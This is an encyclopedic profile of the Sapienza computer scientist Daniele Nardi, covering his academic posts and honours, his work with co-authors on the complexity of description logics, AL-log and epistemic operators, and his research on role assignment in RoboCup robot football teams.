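# Daniele Nardi: career and work in artificial intelligence and robotics

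## Who is Daniele Nardi, and what posts has he held?

Daniele Nardi is an Italian computer scientist and a full professor of artificial intelligence at Sapienza University of Rome, in the Department of Computer, Control and Management Engineering "Antonio Ruberti" (DIAG, from its Italian initials). He first worked in knowledge representation, the branch of AI concerned with writing facts and definitions in a formal language so that a program can draw conclusions from them. In the 1990s he began to apply that work to robots, and much of his later research is in cognitive robotics, the study of robots that use explicit knowledge, reasoning and planning to decide what to do.

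His most prominent international post was president of the RoboCup Federation, from 2011 to 2014. RoboCup is an annual international robotics competition whose stated goal is for robots to beat the human football world champions by 2050. He later directed the national AI laboratory of CINI, the consortium of Italian universities for research in computer science and engineering.

Nardi is important to Italian AI as both an organiser and a researcher. Sapienza started its master's degree in AI and robotics while he chaired the computer engineering curricula, and he later chaired two doctoral programmes, one of them national. Many people now working in the field in Italy probably first met him as a teacher or supervisor.

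### Early work and the chair at Sapienza

Daniele Nardi became a full professor, the top rank in an Italian university, in 2000. The longest biography of him, OECD's *Daniele Nardi*, gives no earlier date. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development publishes it because he sits on one of its expert groups on AI. 5G Italy's *Daniele Nardi* (2019), a conference speaker's biography, also starts with the professorship. Neither gives his degrees, where he studied or his earlier jobs.

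The entry *Daniele Nardi* in a database of computer-science authors lists publications under his name from 1983 onwards. By the mid-1990s he was publishing through Sapienza. *Recent Publications of Daniele Nardi*, a list of twenty items from 1994 to 1998, includes technical reports from the university's Dipartimento di Informatica e Sistemistica (DIS), later renamed DIAG. One of these reports is the proceedings of a 1995 international workshop on description logics, which are formal languages that define classes of things and the relations between them. Nardi edited the proceedings with Alexander Borgida, Maurizio Lenzerini and Peter Patel-Schneider.

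The same list gives a fair picture of his work in the years before his promotion. Eight of the items are listed under description logics and five under reasoning about knowledge. Another five deal with finding information on the Web, and two with programs that generate explanations and tutorials for spreadsheet users. Only one title concerns a robot. It is a 1996 paper on moving a robot by means of knowledge representation, which Nardi wrote with Giuseppe De Giacomo, Luca Iocchi and Riccardo Rosati, and it is listed under "Description Logics". Nardi first used robots to try out logic, and they became his main subject only later.

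In May 2002, Nardi lectured in a doctoral course on cognitive robotics. His slides, *Coordination in Multi-Robot Systems* (Nardi, 2002), deal with groups of robots that work in the same environment.

### The robotics laboratory

Nardi leads DIAG's research group in AI and robotics. The group is named "Artificial Intelligence and Robotics" in his OECD biography, but "Cognitive Robot Teams" in his 2019 5G Italy biography and in Castagnini's *The Nao's Gigi Buffon*, an interview with a member of the group just back from the 2016 RoboCup. These are probably the old and new names of one laboratory, since both biographies list almost the same applications for its work: help for elderly people, disaster response, cultural heritage, precision agriculture (farming that treats each plant or patch of soil according to measurements) and robot football.

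Castagnini credits Nardi with creating SPQR, the robot football team. The laboratory's other subjects in 2019 were more general. It worked on how robots work out where they are, find a route, recognise what their sensors pick up, cooperate with other robots and understand people who speak to them.

Most of the money came from outside grants. 5G Italy describes Nardi as principal investigator of several collaborative projects under FP7 and Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programmes for 2007–2013 and 2014–2020. Sapienza University of Rome's list of the laboratory's projects includes a smaller one, AGR-o-RAMA, on monitoring by agricultural robots, which the Lazio region and the EU funded. An institute of Italy's National Research Council coordinated it, with Sapienza and Roma Tre University as partners. Nardi led Sapienza's part, worth €48,926.35, about a third of the total budget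 of €149,986.88. The same list includes CANOPIES, a larger agricultural project in which human workers and teams of robots share farm work. Horizon 2020 funded it from 2021 to 2024.

### Teaching and degree programmes

Nardi taught AI courses at Sapienza for more than twenty years, according to the OECD. He also influenced what others taught through the administrative posts he held.

The first result was the master's degree in Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, which began in 2009, when Nardi chaired the computer engineering curricula. It gave engineering students a full two-year qualification, taken after a three-year bachelor's, in a subject they might otherwise have studied only through a few optional courses. Ten years later, 5G Italy still listed Nardi as the degree's contact person and the teacher of its "Artificial Intelligence" course.

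He also chaired Sapienza's PhD programme in Engineering in Computer Science and the National PhD programme in Artificial Intelligence, which universities and research bodies across Italy run together. The OECD describes both posts in the past tense but gives no dates.

Nardi was also the faculty's coordinator for student exchange in 2019 and, at some point, its vice-dean for international relations.

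Nardi also taught pre-university students. He began taking part in RomeCup, a robotics competition and education event in Rome, at its first edition in 2007, according to its organiser, Fondazione Mondo Digitale. Sapienza's contribution to the event included workshops on robotics in education and talks for pupils choosing a degree.

When the RoboCup Federation elected Nardi president, Fondazione Mondo Digitale reported the news in *Robotics* and described him as head of the DIAG department. The OECD biography lists his posts down to the level of vice-dean but does not include this one. He led a laboratory within the department, and the foundation may well have confused the two.

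### The EurAI fellowship and other honours

Nardi's main scientific honour is his fellowship of the European Association for Artificial Intelligence (EurAI), a federation of national AI societies called ECCAI until the 2010s. ECCAI (2009) announced him as one of seven new fellows that year, alongside Hector Geffner, Francisco Herrera, Ian Horrocks, Gerhard Lakemeyer, Jérôme Lang and Pierre Marquis. Several of them worked on logic and knowledge representation, as Nardi had.

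The association started the programme in 1999 to recognise "significant, sustained contributions" to AI in Europe. The rules closest in time to Nardi's election are in De Giacomo (2012), *ECCAI Fellow*, an entry in Sapienza's research archive for a colleague's fellowship three years later. A national society or two existing fellows from different countries could nominate a candidate by submitting a CV and three letters of reference. Candidates had usually contributed to AI for at least ten years after a PhD, or had reached an equivalent stage. A committee of six fellows and the ECCAI chair chose five to ten people a year. Publications were the usual evidence, but leadership in the societies and service to the field also counted.

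*General Assembly Belfast, Northern Ireland* (2009), the minutes of ECCAI's assembly of 28 August 2009, records eight nominations and seven new fellows. That is a high acceptance rate, but most of the selection happens earlier, when societies decide whom to nominate. Fellows also may not exceed 3% of the membership. By 2009 the association was close enough to that limit for the assembly to discuss whether to tighten the process or stop counting retired fellows.

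The criteria have since become more explicit about research. In its 2025 call, *How to apply to the Fellows program*, EurAI asks for "exceptional distinction in AI in Europe" and explains that most cases rest on the publication record, either through citations that indicate a deep influence on the field or through results of unusual depth. It also limits each member society to three nominations. Nardi was selected under the older criteria, which differ from the 2025 ones more in wording than in substance.

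Other Sapienza researchers have also been elected fellows. De Giacomo became one in 2012 and Rosati some time after. An undated department notice, Sapienza University of Rome's *EurAI Fellowship for Riccardo Rosati*, puts the university's total at five, the highest in Italy. At least three of the four people who wrote the 1996 robot paper therefore became fellows, which is good evidence that the small group in Rome was strong.

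In the same year, Nardi became an associate editor of *AI Communications*, a journal with close ties to the association. The Belfast minutes list him as one of twelve new associate editors. The editor-in-chief, Enrico Giunchiglia, had rebuilt the board and given the associate editors more responsibility.

Nardi's OECD biography credits him with "several" best-paper awards but names no paper, conference or year, so the claim is hard to verify and deserves little weight.

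### The size of his publication record

Counts of Nardi's papers exceed 300, but all of them are somewhat too high. The author database that starts in 1983 lists at least 323 papers, the newest from October 2025. The computer-science bibliography dblp, in its entry *Daniele Nardi*, listed 332 publications by February 2025: 79 journal articles, 213 conference papers, and 40 preprints and other informal publications.

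These figures include duplicates and, it seems, another person's papers. Dblp lists a paper twice if it came out first as a preprint and then at a conference, as happened with EMPOWER, a 2024 paper on robot planning. Without the 40 informal items, the total drops to 292. Both databases also include studies of how people find their way by the slope of the ground or by sound, in journals such as *Spatial Cognition & Computation*. These look like the work of a psychologist also called Daniele Nardi, and at least five have appeared since 2015. The professor's publication list on Sapienza University of Rome's doctoral site omits the 2021 study of slope. The professor had probably published somewhat fewer than 290 journal and conference papers by early 2025.

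Dblp lists eleven conference papers for 2024, and Nardi is the last or second-to-last author on every one, which in engineering is usually the supervisor's place. The only two entries from 2020 to February 2025 with Nardi as first author are psychology papers, presumably the namesake's. The recent output is therefore mostly the work of a laboratory, with doctoral students and younger colleagues as lead authors, and the total doesn't measure how much Nardi wrote himself. The topics range from tracking grapes in a vineyard to reading aids for children with learning difficulties.

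His OECD profile gives an h-index above 53, meaning that at least 53 of his papers have at least 53 citations each. The profile does not name the database used, and h-indexes vary a good deal between databases.

### Posts since 2021

On 19 July 2021 CINI announced in *Consorzio Interuniversitario Nazionale per l'informatica* (2021) that its governing board had approved new directors, including Nardi, for several of its national laboratories, with three-year terms. The consortium, whose administrative office is in the DIAG building, then had 49 public universities as members and more than 1,300 academics. According to the OECD profile, Nardi's laboratory is the one for Artificial Intelligence and Intelligent Systems (AIIS). The profile is undated, but because it includes this post, it must come from July 2021 or later, as must its reference to his place in the OECD's expert group on AI, data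 and privacy.

The undated course directory of Sapienza University of Rome lists Daniele Nardi at DIAG with two courses: a seminar in English for second-year students of the master's degree he helped to start, and a first-year programming course in Italian for students of computer and control engineering. He holds office hours online on Tuesday evenings. The university's doctoral site gives his rank as full professor (*professore ordinario*) and lists publications into 2025. Neither entry indicates that he has retired or become emeritus, but neither confirms his position in 2026.

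## What did he contribute to the logic of knowledge representation?

Most of Nardi's work in logic concerns description logics, in which concepts stand for classes of things and roles stand for relations between them. He wrote all the main papers with co-authors. Together they studied how much computing it takes to draw a conclusion from definitions written in such a language, and looked for ways to add rules and assumptions while still guaranteeing an answer.

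A richer language can express more about the world, but reasoning in it usually takes longer. In the opening chapter of *The Description Logic Handbook* (2003), Nardi and Ronald Brachman trace the study of this trade-off to a 1984 paper on subsumption by Brachman and Hector Levesque. One concept subsumes another when every instance of the second must also be an instance of the first. For example, "person" subsumes "woman" if a woman is defined as a female person. Brachman and Levesque showed that in a small language, FL⁻, a program can settle any subsumption question in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Adding one more construct to the language made the problem co-NP-hard, and every known method for co-NP-hard problems can need exponentially many steps.

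Early programs also gave wrong answers. They turned the two definitions into graphs and checked whether one graph fitted inside the other. A "yes" was reliable, but a "no" could be wrong, because the comparison missed some consequences of the definitions.

### ALC and a worked inference

Manfred Schmidt-Schauß and Gert Smolka devised the first complete method that did not rely on comparing graphs, as Donini, Lenzerini and colleagues (1995) acknowledge in *The Complexity of Concept Languages*. Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka's language, ALC, has five ways of building a concept from simpler ones.

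| Constructor | Notation | What belongs to the concept |
|---|---|---|
| and | C ⊓ D | things in both C and D |
| or | C ⊔ D | things in C, in D or in both |
| not | ¬C | everything outside C |
| some | ∃R.C | things with at least one R-link to a C |
| only | ∀R.C | things whose R-links all lead to a C |

An interpretation consists of a collection of individuals, a subset of them for each basic concept, and a set of ordered pairs of them for each role. The table then determines the meaning of every longer expression. An "only" expression also covers individuals with no links through the role, so a robot without teammates counts as having only humanoid teammates.

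A concept is satisfiable if at least one interpretation gives it a member. Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka's method tests this by trying to build one. Take a thing that has some teammate that is not humanoid, while all its teammates are humanoid:

∃hasTeammate.¬Humanoid ⊓ ∀hasTeammate.Humanoid

1. Assume that an individual x belongs to this concept.
2. By the rule for "and", x belongs to each half separately.
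3. The "some" half requires a teammate, so create a new individual y, record that y is a teammate of x, and record that y is not humanoid.
4. The "only" half applies to every teammate of x, so record that y is humanoid.
5. Now y is both humanoid and not humanoid, which is a contradiction.

None of these steps involved a choice, so there is no other way to build an example and the concept is unsatisfiable.

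If all the teammates must instead be humanoid *or wheeled*, step 4 splits into two cases. The humanoid case leads to the same contradiction as before. In the other case, y is wheeled and not humanoid, so there is no contradiction, and x and y form an example of the concept.

The same procedure decides subsumption, because D subsumes C exactly when "C and not D" is unsatisfiable. The contradiction in step 5 therefore also proves that anything whose teammates are all humanoid has no non-humanoid teammate.

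### The complexity results

Donini, Lenzerini, Nardi and Werner Nutt used an extended form of this method to measure how hard reasoning is in a family of languages. They published a short version in 1991, the full research report in 1995, and the journal article *The Complexity of Concept Languages* in 1997.

Their starting point was a core language called AL. It has "and", "only", "not" for basic concepts, and a weak "some" that can require a teammate without specifying its kind. To this they added every combination of four constructs:

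- "or" (U, for union);
- the full "some" of ALC (E);
- number restrictions, such as "at least three children" (N);
- role intersection (R), which can combine "has child" and "has female relative" into "has daughter".

That makes sixteen languages, and the 1995 report classifies fifteen of them. ALC is the language with both "or" and full "some", because together they allow "not" in front of any concept.

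The results use four standard classes. Polynomial problems are the tractable ones. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly, and in co-NP if every "no" answer does. PSPACE contains the problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class. The class given below for each language applies both to showing that a concept is unsatisfiable and to showing that one concept subsumes another.

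| Languages | Class |
|---|---|
| AL, ALN | polynomial |
| ALE, ALR, ALER | NP-complete |
| ALU, ALUN | co-NP-complete |
| ALC and seven others: ALUR, ALNR, ALCN, ALCR, ALUNR, ALENR, ALCNR | PSPACE-complete |
| ALEN | left open in 1995: NP-hard and co-NP-hard, and within PSPACE |

"Or" and "some" appear in different rows because they make the calculation harder in different ways. Each "or" can split the calculation in two, so twenty of them can produce about a million cases. A concept is unsatisfiable only if every case fails.

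"Some" makes a single case bigger. Suppose a robot must have a teammate with a camera and a teammate with a gripper, and "only" applies the same two requirements to its teammates, their teammates and so on. Each extra level lengthens the concept by a fixed amount but doubles the number of new individuals the method creates. Even so, one chain of teammates that ends in a contradiction is enough to prove the concept unsatisfiable, which is why unsatisfiability in ALE is in NP.

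ALC has both problems, yet reasoning in it needs only a modest amount of memory. A contradiction always concerns a single individual and the things directly linked to it, and no chain of linked individuals can be longer than the concept. A program can therefore explore one chain, erase it and start on the next.

The less obvious results concern constructs that act like "or" or "some" without looking like them. If a robot may have at most two teammates and the calculation has produced three, two of the three must be the same individual, and the program has to try the possible pairs, just as it would have to try the alternatives in an "or". Role intersection can similarly imitate the full "some". AL stays polynomial with number restrictions alone and becomes NP-complete with role intersection alone, but with both it is PSPACE-complete. Someone designing a language could easily add both without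 expecting this increase in complexity.

Several entries in the table come from earlier work. Schmidt-Schauß and Smolka had proved the result for ALC, and also that satisfiability is polynomial in AL and unsatisfiability is co-NP-complete in ALU. Donini, Hollunder, Nardi and three colleagues had determined the complexity of ALE in *The Complexity of Existential Quantification in Concept Languages* (1991). Bernhard Nebel had shown that subsumption in ALNR is co-NP-hard. The four authors strengthened this result to PSPACE-completeness, and did the same for FL, the harder of Brachman and Levesque's two languages.

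Nardi's part in the proofs can't be identified. Both papers list their authors alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't show who contributed what.

All these classes describe the worst case. Donini and colleagues accept that practically every interesting construct makes the worst case intractable, but they reject the conclusion that description logics are useless. They call for study of the average cases that occur in practice. Jon Doyle and Ramesh Patil had criticised worst-case analysis in 1991 for neglecting such cases, and Nardi and Brachman concede in the Handbook that complexity alone may not be enough to judge performance. Their example is Nebel's proof that replacing defined terms with their definitions can make reasoning much harder, even though definitions that cause serious trouble do not seem to occur in practice.

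The PSPACE upper bound for languages with number restrictions assumes that each number is written as a string of marks, so the number in "at most 1,000" takes up a thousand symbols. Nardi and his coauthors did not know whether the bound also held for ordinary binary notation.

The analysis was still useful to programmers. Its hard cases exposed programs that missed valid conclusions and served as test problems for comparing systems. The step-by-step method also became the basis of working software after programmers added ways to avoid unnecessary search. The table is probably a better guide to where a program may fail than to how long it will take on an ordinary set of definitions.

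### AL-log: adding rules to definitions

In 1998 Donini, Lenzerini, Nardi and Andrea Schaerf published AL-log, a system that joins ALC to Datalog, a database language of if-then rules. Concepts in ALC have no variables, so ALC cannot express a rule such as "two robots conflict if they are chasing the same ball". Datalog can express this rule by repeating a variable that stands for the ball.

ALC and Datalog are hard to combine because they treat missing information differently. ALC makes an open-world assumption, under which a fact absent from the knowledge base may still be true. Datalog makes a closed-world assumption and treats such a fact as false. Rosati (2006) notes in *DL+log* that reasoning becomes undecidable if Datalog and a description logic are fully integrated, which means that no program can be sure of answering every question.

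AL-log therefore limits the contact between them. A rule can use ALC concepts only as constraints on its variables, as in this invented example:

> needsCheck(X) ← onPitch(X) & X : Humanoid
> needsCheck(X) ← onPitch(X) & X : Wheeled

The first line means that X needs a check if X is on the pitch and is humanoid. The part after "&" is the constraint. In *Building Rules on Top of Ontologies for the Semantic Web*, Lisi (2007) lists the conditions that keep the combination safe. Datalog predicates and ALC concepts must have different names, both parts must refer to the same named individuals, and every variable in a constraint must also occur in the Datalog part of the rule.

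Suppose that a robot r1 is on the pitch and that ALC records it as "humanoid or wheeled", without specifying which. When the program is asked whether r1 needs a check, the first rule gives "yes, if r1 is humanoid" and the second gives "yes, if r1 is wheeled". Neither settles the question alone, so the program collects both and uses the ALC method to test whether r1 could be neither humanoid nor wheeled. That would contradict the record, so r1 needs a check, even though it isn't known which rule applies.

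Donini and his co-authors proved that this procedure gives all and only the correct answers. *Learning Onto-Relational Rules with Inductive Logic Programming* (2012) gives its running time as nondeterministic exponential, so it can be slow. The rules apply only to individuals that the knowledge base names. They can use the definitions but cannot add to them, because no rule can conclude that something belongs to an ALC concept. Rosati calls the loss of expressive power from safety conditions of this kind "a strong limitation".

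Lisi chose AL-log as the language for a method that learns rules from data, which shows that it was useful outside the group that designed it. She also reports Rosati's suggestion that AL-log could be a blueprint for rule languages on the Web, but this is weaker evidence of outside interest because Rosati is a regular co-author of Nardi's.

### Reasoning about what the system knows

Many practical systems had features that ordinary logic could not describe. One is the procedural rule, which fires only when its condition is already known to hold. *An Epistemic Operator for Description Logics*, a 1998 article that Nardi co-wrote, gives such rules an exact meaning with an operator K, read as "it is known that". For example, the rule K Humanoid ⊑ NeedsCheck applies to anything known to be humanoid. The ordinary statement that all humanoids need a check also implies that anything that doesn't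 need a check isn't humanoid, but the rule does not support that inference.

With K, users can also ask closed-world questions. If a knowledge base lists three teammates of r1, all humanoid, it does not follow in ALC that all of r1's teammates are humanoid, since there may be a fourth. With K, a user can ask whether all the *known* teammates are known to be humanoid, and the answer is yes.

A second operator, A, stands for what the system assumes. In *Autoepistemic Description Logics* (1997), Donini, Nardi and Rosati took both operators from MKNF, Vladimir Lifschitz's logic of minimal knowledge and negation as failure. "Minimal knowledge" means that the system knows only what its knowledge base requires it to know. "Negation as failure" means that the system treats any statement it cannot derive as false.

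The two operators together can express defaults, which are conclusions that hold unless something contradicts them:

K Humanoid ⊓ ¬A¬CanWalk ⊑ K CanWalk

If r1 is known to be humanoid and nothing rules out that it can walk, the system concludes that it can. If new information shows that r1 has a broken leg and cannot walk, the system withdraws the conclusion. In ordinary logic, a new fact can add conclusions but never remove them.

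Donini, Nardi and Rosati (2002), in *Description Logics of Minimal Knowledge and Negation as Failure*, extended the approach and gave a procedure for answering queries that always terminates on knowledge bases of a restricted form. *The Complexity of Circumscription in DLs* (2014) compares this version with the 1997 one, which works with any description logic in which a program can always decide whether an individual belongs to a concept. The 2002 version is restricted to ALC but lets the operators interact more freely with "some" and "only".

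The logic was also meant to handle integrity constraints, such as a requirement that the database record a serial number for every robot. This requirement applies to the system's knowledge, since a robot may have a serial number that nobody entered. *Bridging the Gap Between OWL and Relational Databases* acknowledges that approaches of this kind solve the problem "to a certain extent", but looks for a different solution.

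Boris Motik and Rosati later used MKNF in *Reconciling Description Logics and Rules* to combine rules and definitions more closely than AL-log could. *Hybrid MKNF with Classical Negation in the Rule Component* (2026) continues this work and still has a safety condition much like AL-log's: every variable in a rule must also occur in a part of the rule's condition that does not use the description logic's vocabulary. Nardi's papers are an early part of this line of research, but Lifschitz developed the underlying logic and other people developed the later systems.

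### The Handbook and the link to OWL

Nardi was one of the editors of *The Description Logic Handbook* (2003), alongside Franz Baader, Deborah McGuinness and Peter Patel-Schneider. Its sixteen chapters cover theory, software and applications such as medical vocabularies, product configuration and databases.

He wrote only the introduction, with Brachman. His name comes first, against alphabetical order, which suggests that he did more of the writing. Donini wrote the chapter on complexity, and Lenzerini, Rosati and Alexander Borgida wrote the one on databases. The introduction is mainly a history and a guide to the field, and it explains why researchers had moved on from the languages in the 1997 classification. They had come to accept harder reasoning in exchange for more expressive languages, as long as a program could always reach an answer.

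The web ontology language OWL is a product of that change. It lets people publish definitions on the Web in a form that programs can reason with. According to Lisi, it is based on SHOIN(D), a very expressive description logic studied by Ian Horrocks and colleagues. Horrocks, McGuinness and Christopher Welty wrote the Handbook's chapter on OWL's forerunners, OIL and DAML+OIL. Others designed OWL, but Nardi helped to work out and explain the theory behind it. OWL contains all five constructors of ALC, with "some" and "only" named *someValuesFrom* and *allValuesFrom*. A complete OWL reasoner would also reject the robot with the impossible teammate.

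## How did he apply reasoning to robot teams, and what did he do in RoboCup?

A football robot sees only part of the pitch, and its estimates of its own position and the ball's are often wrong. Opponents get in its way. It also has little time to reason, because a plan that takes ten seconds to compute is out of date before the robot can use it. In Nardi's work on description logics, by contrast, the facts did not change while the program reasoned.

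Nardi, Iocchi and Aiello explain in their 2013 retrospective, *RoboCup@Sapienza*, that the RoboCup leagues pose different problems. In the small-size league, an external camera gives each team an accurate view of the whole field, so the main problems are speed and planning. Mid-size robots, about 50 cm across, carry their own sensors and have to combine what they detect. In the Standard Platform League, all teams use the same model of robot and compete on software. The simulation leagues use no physical robots and focus on coordination, learning and strategy.

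### From ART to SPQR

Luigia Carlucci Aiello of Sapienza and Enrico Pagello of Padua introduced RoboCup to Italian AI researchers at a workshop in autumn 1997. The national team that followed, the Azzurra Robot Team (ART), had robots from several universities, and Nardi was its technical coordinator. ART first played at RoboCup 1998 in Paris and came second in the mid-size league in Stockholm in 1999. In 2000 it won a European championship, played at RoboCup in Melbourne and disbanded.

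By then Sapienza was also competing on its own with Sony's four-legged Aibo robots, as the team SPQR ("Soccer Players Quadruped Robots"). Nardi and his co-authors date the team from 2001 in one passage but say in another that it came fourth in the Aibo league in 2000. SPQR reached the quarter-finals with later Aibo models and switched in 2008 to the NAO, a small humanoid robot.

In 2011 the NAO team went out on penalty kicks in the second round in Istanbul, Fondazione Mondo Digitale reported. In 2013 it won the Iranian Open and came third in the German Open. At that year's RoboCup it won four games in a row, lost the fifth and went out on goal difference. It came fifth in 2024, with five wins and two defeats, according to Fondazione Mondo Digitale's *Team SPQR Ranks 3rd Globally*. In 2026 it reached the final of a tournament for large humanoids in Beijing and lost to Tsinghua University's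 team, which had won the large division at RoboCup that year.

SPQR has never won the world title in its main league, the RoboCup Standard Platform League. The league lists 17 NAO championships from 2008 to 2025, of which B-Human won twelve and four other teams won the other five. Vincenzo Suriani has led SPQR's master's and doctoral students since 2017, with Nardi and Luca Iocchi as advisers, so the team's recent results are not mainly Nardi's own.

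### A classification of robot teams

*Multirobot systems*, a 2004 survey of research on robot groups by Alessandro Farinelli, Iocchi and Nardi, proposed a way to classify such groups by how they coordinate. Nardi had set out definitions for this classification in his 2002 doctoral lecture, where he argued that a group of robots is neither a single robot multiplied nor just another collection of software agents. He also listed the reasons for building one: better or more reliable performance, the study of biological or complex systems and, for RoboCup, "win championship".

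The table uses the definitions from the lecture. ART and the NAO teams are real examples, and the others are invented.

| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | Robots share a task: a football team | Robots only share a space: two firms' delivery robots in one corridor |
| Knowledge | Robots have information about their teammates: ART | They have none: litter collectors that treat each other as obstacles |
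| Coordination | Strong, with an agreed protocol: ART | Weak, without one: robots that keep clear of any teammate near the ball |
| Organisation | Centralised: one robot gives all the others their jobs | Distributed, with no leader: ART |
| Communication | Direct: ART's radio messages | Indirect: robots that leave marks for others to find |
| Composition | Same hardware and software: a team of NAOs | Different hardware or software: ART |
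| Architecture | Reactive: a blocked robot looks for another route | Deliberative: the team gives the blocked robot's job to another |

Some systems fall in between. Under "weak centralisation", for example, there is a leader, but different robots can take that position during a mission.

The dimensions also affect one another. Nardi concluded that reactive designs suit robots that could each do the job alone, such as the litter collectors, while tasks that need coordination call for deliberation. Football seems to need both, because a robot must react to the ball at once but should not chase it if a teammate is closer.

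### How the robots divide the roles

ART's robots differed in their mechanics, sensors and software, so they needed a simple common method of coordination. Castelpietra, Iocchi and colleagues describe it in *Communication and Coordination among heterogeneous Mid-size players*. The robots first vote on a formation, which is a list of roles in order of importance. Each robot then calculates its utility in every role and broadcasts the numbers. Next, each robot works down the list, assigning each role to the free robot with the highest utility for it. All the robots do the same calculation on the same numbers, so they reach the same answer without a leader.

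For the role of going to the ball, each robot estimated its time in seconds, and the robot with the lowest estimate took the role. The robot divided its distance to the ball by its average speed, then added 1 second if it could not see the ball, 1.4 if something was in the way and 10 if it was stuck. It added another 1.8 seconds if it did not already have the role. If the robot with the role needed 4 seconds and a teammate needed 3, the teammate's estimate would become 4.8 and the roles would stay the same. Without the extra 1.8 seconds, two robots at similar distances might swap roles every time their estimates changed slightly.

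The team analysed data from five matches at the European championship in 2000. On average, at least one robot was going to the ball 87.6% of the time and one was defending 93% of the time. The supporting role was filled only 68.3% of the time, and less than 40% in two matches. Roles changed about every seven seconds. Lost messages made about one change in ten unstable, usually for about 0.3 seconds. If two robots could not communicate at all, both went for the ball, which hurt the team but left neither idle. Castelpietra and colleagues report no comparable matches with fixed roles, so it is hard to tell how much the method improved the team's play.

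Filling the roles in order does not always give the highest total utility. In this invented case, higher numbers are better:

| Robot | Attacker | Defender | Supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

A becomes the attacker, with 0.9. C is the better defender of the two robots left, with 0.6 against B's 0.2, so B becomes the supporter, with 0.4. The total is 1.9. The best assignment is B as attacker, A as defender and C as supporter, for a total of 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.5 = 2.0.

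A team may still prefer the simpler rule because it puts the best attacker on the ball, whereas maximizing total utility gives every role equal weight. The utilities are also rough estimates, so a difference of 0.1 may mean nothing.

Stability is another reason for using the simple rule. Suppose B's utility as supporter rises from 0.4 to 0.55. The simple rule gives the same roles as before, but the assignment with the highest total now has A attacking, C defending and B supporting, at 2.05. Under the highest-total rule, all three robots would therefore have to switch. If B had the new figure and the other two still had the old one, B would move to support while A stayed in defence and C in support, leaving no attacker. Computing time matters less, since three robots can fill three roles in only six ways.

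*Distributed coordination in heterogeneous multi-robot systems* (Iocchi, Nardi and colleagues, 2003) presented the method as a general one for robot teams. *Multi Robot Coordination in Highly Dynamic Environments* (Suriani, Affinita and colleagues, including Nardi, 2025) explains that SPQR still fills roles in order of priority. It describes the rule as a simplified version of the Hungarian algorithm, a standard exact method for assignment problems. The stated aim is to maximise total utility, but the example above shows that such a rule can miss the maximum.

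The robots can now send far fewer messages. The Standard Platform League used to allow each robot five a second. By 2023 a team of seven had 1,200 for a whole match, or about one per robot every seven seconds over twenty minutes of play, which is roughly how often ART's robots changed roles. Each SPQR robot therefore estimates its teammates' information as well as its own and works out everyone's role itself. It predicts the ball's path from its last measured speed, and sends a message only after certain events, such as the referee's whistle or the sighting of a lost ball. When choosing which roles to fill, it gives priority to those close to positions far from the opponents.

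The complete method cut by 52% the time during which several robots took the striker's role. Most of the data came from a simulator. The team also used the method at RoboCup 2023, but assessed it there only by observation. *Multi-Agent Coordination for a Partially Observable and Dynamic Robot Soccer Environment* (Affinita, Volpi and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier version's test in 60 minutes of simulated play. In both studies, most of the improvement came from sending messages only when something happened.

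A robot with a role also needs a plan of action. The group had a background in knowledge representation and its long-term aim was to write such plans explicitly, but it spent the first few years on basic skills. It then developed Petri Net Plans, diagrams in which markers move as actions start and finish. Several markers can move at once, so a plan can include parallel actions, interruptions and messages between robots. The group used these diagrams to model a pass between two Aibos, and the demonstration won an award at a 2008 conference on software agents.

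### Offices in the RoboCup Federation

Nardi became a trustee of the RoboCup Federation in 2003, was vice-president from 2008 to 2011, and was then president until 2014. The federation now lists him as a former trustee. He is also an emeritus co-chair of the RoboCup committee of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society.

Specific decisions are hard to trace to his presidency. The 2013 retrospective lists his offices but none of his decisions. It describes RoboCup@Work, a league for industrial robots, as a recent addition, and reports that his group joined RoCKIn, a European project on robot competitions, in January 2013. This is not enough evidence to credit him, as president, with either.

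### Are competitions good research?

Unlike a laboratory demonstration, a competition requires a complete system to work on a fixed day, away from the laboratory and against other people's solutions to the same problem. In the league for home robots, teams do not see the test apartment's layout beforehand, and some tests take place in real restaurants and shops. Nardi and colleagues also point to products and systems that grew out of RoboCup, including Kiva Systems' warehouse robots and the Quince robot used at Fukushima. Their own best example is ARGOS, which tracks boats on Venice's Grand Canal and draws on their experience tracking robots and a ball on a green carpet.

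The usual objection to RoboCup is that teams tune their robots to the rules. Sapienza's early work partly supports this, since its first method for working out a robot's position relied on the lines of a football pitch, but the group went on to make localisation and mapping a general line of research. Rule changes also limit this tuning by making old tricks useless. For instance, after the league cut the number of messages, teams could no longer rely on constant radio contact.

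A match score also cannot show which method worked, because it depends on walking, vision, tactics and luck. SPQR measured its role assignment in a simulator, perhaps for this reason, but at least because it could not get useful figures otherwise. The subtitle of *Competitions for Benchmarking*, a 2015 article in the author database's list of Nardi's papers, suggests scoring separate functions as well as whole tasks, which would be a partial remedy.

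The retrospective describes the drawbacks of competing. Few funding agencies paid for competition teams, so the group relied on the university, sponsors and money left over from other projects. Football robots broke more often than ordinary ones. Students wrote much of the software in a final rush and then left, usually without making it reusable. Competition also put teams under stress and sometimes soured relations between members.

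Nardi and his co-authors still thought the effort was worthwhile, and they credited RoboCup with helping to create Sapienza's master's degree in AI and robotics. More than 200 students had taken part, and at least half of them had the chance to go to an international event. Nardi and his co-authors are not neutral judges, but the educational benefit is easier to accept than the claim that competitions produce better research, because nobody can say what the same people would have achieved with ordinary projects.

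### The 2050 goal in 2026

The goal of beating the human world champions by 2050 still stands. RoboCup has added other goals, including rescue, help in the home, manufacturing and education, which Nardi and his co-authors describe in *RoboCup* (Asada, Stone and colleagues, 2019).

The football leagues are shifting their focus to humanoids. In AIhub's *Taking humanoid soccer to the next level* (2026), RoboCup trustee Alessandra Rossi explains that the Standard Platform League is merging with the league for child-sized humanoids. The federation has partnered with three robot makers, Unitree, Fourier and Booster, but in January 2026 it expected to allow several kinds of robot. Outside football, the Smart Manufacturing League has replaced the Logistics League. RoboCup 2026 took place in Incheon, South Korea. The federation's new president, Pedro Lima, worked with Nardi on Petri Net Plans.

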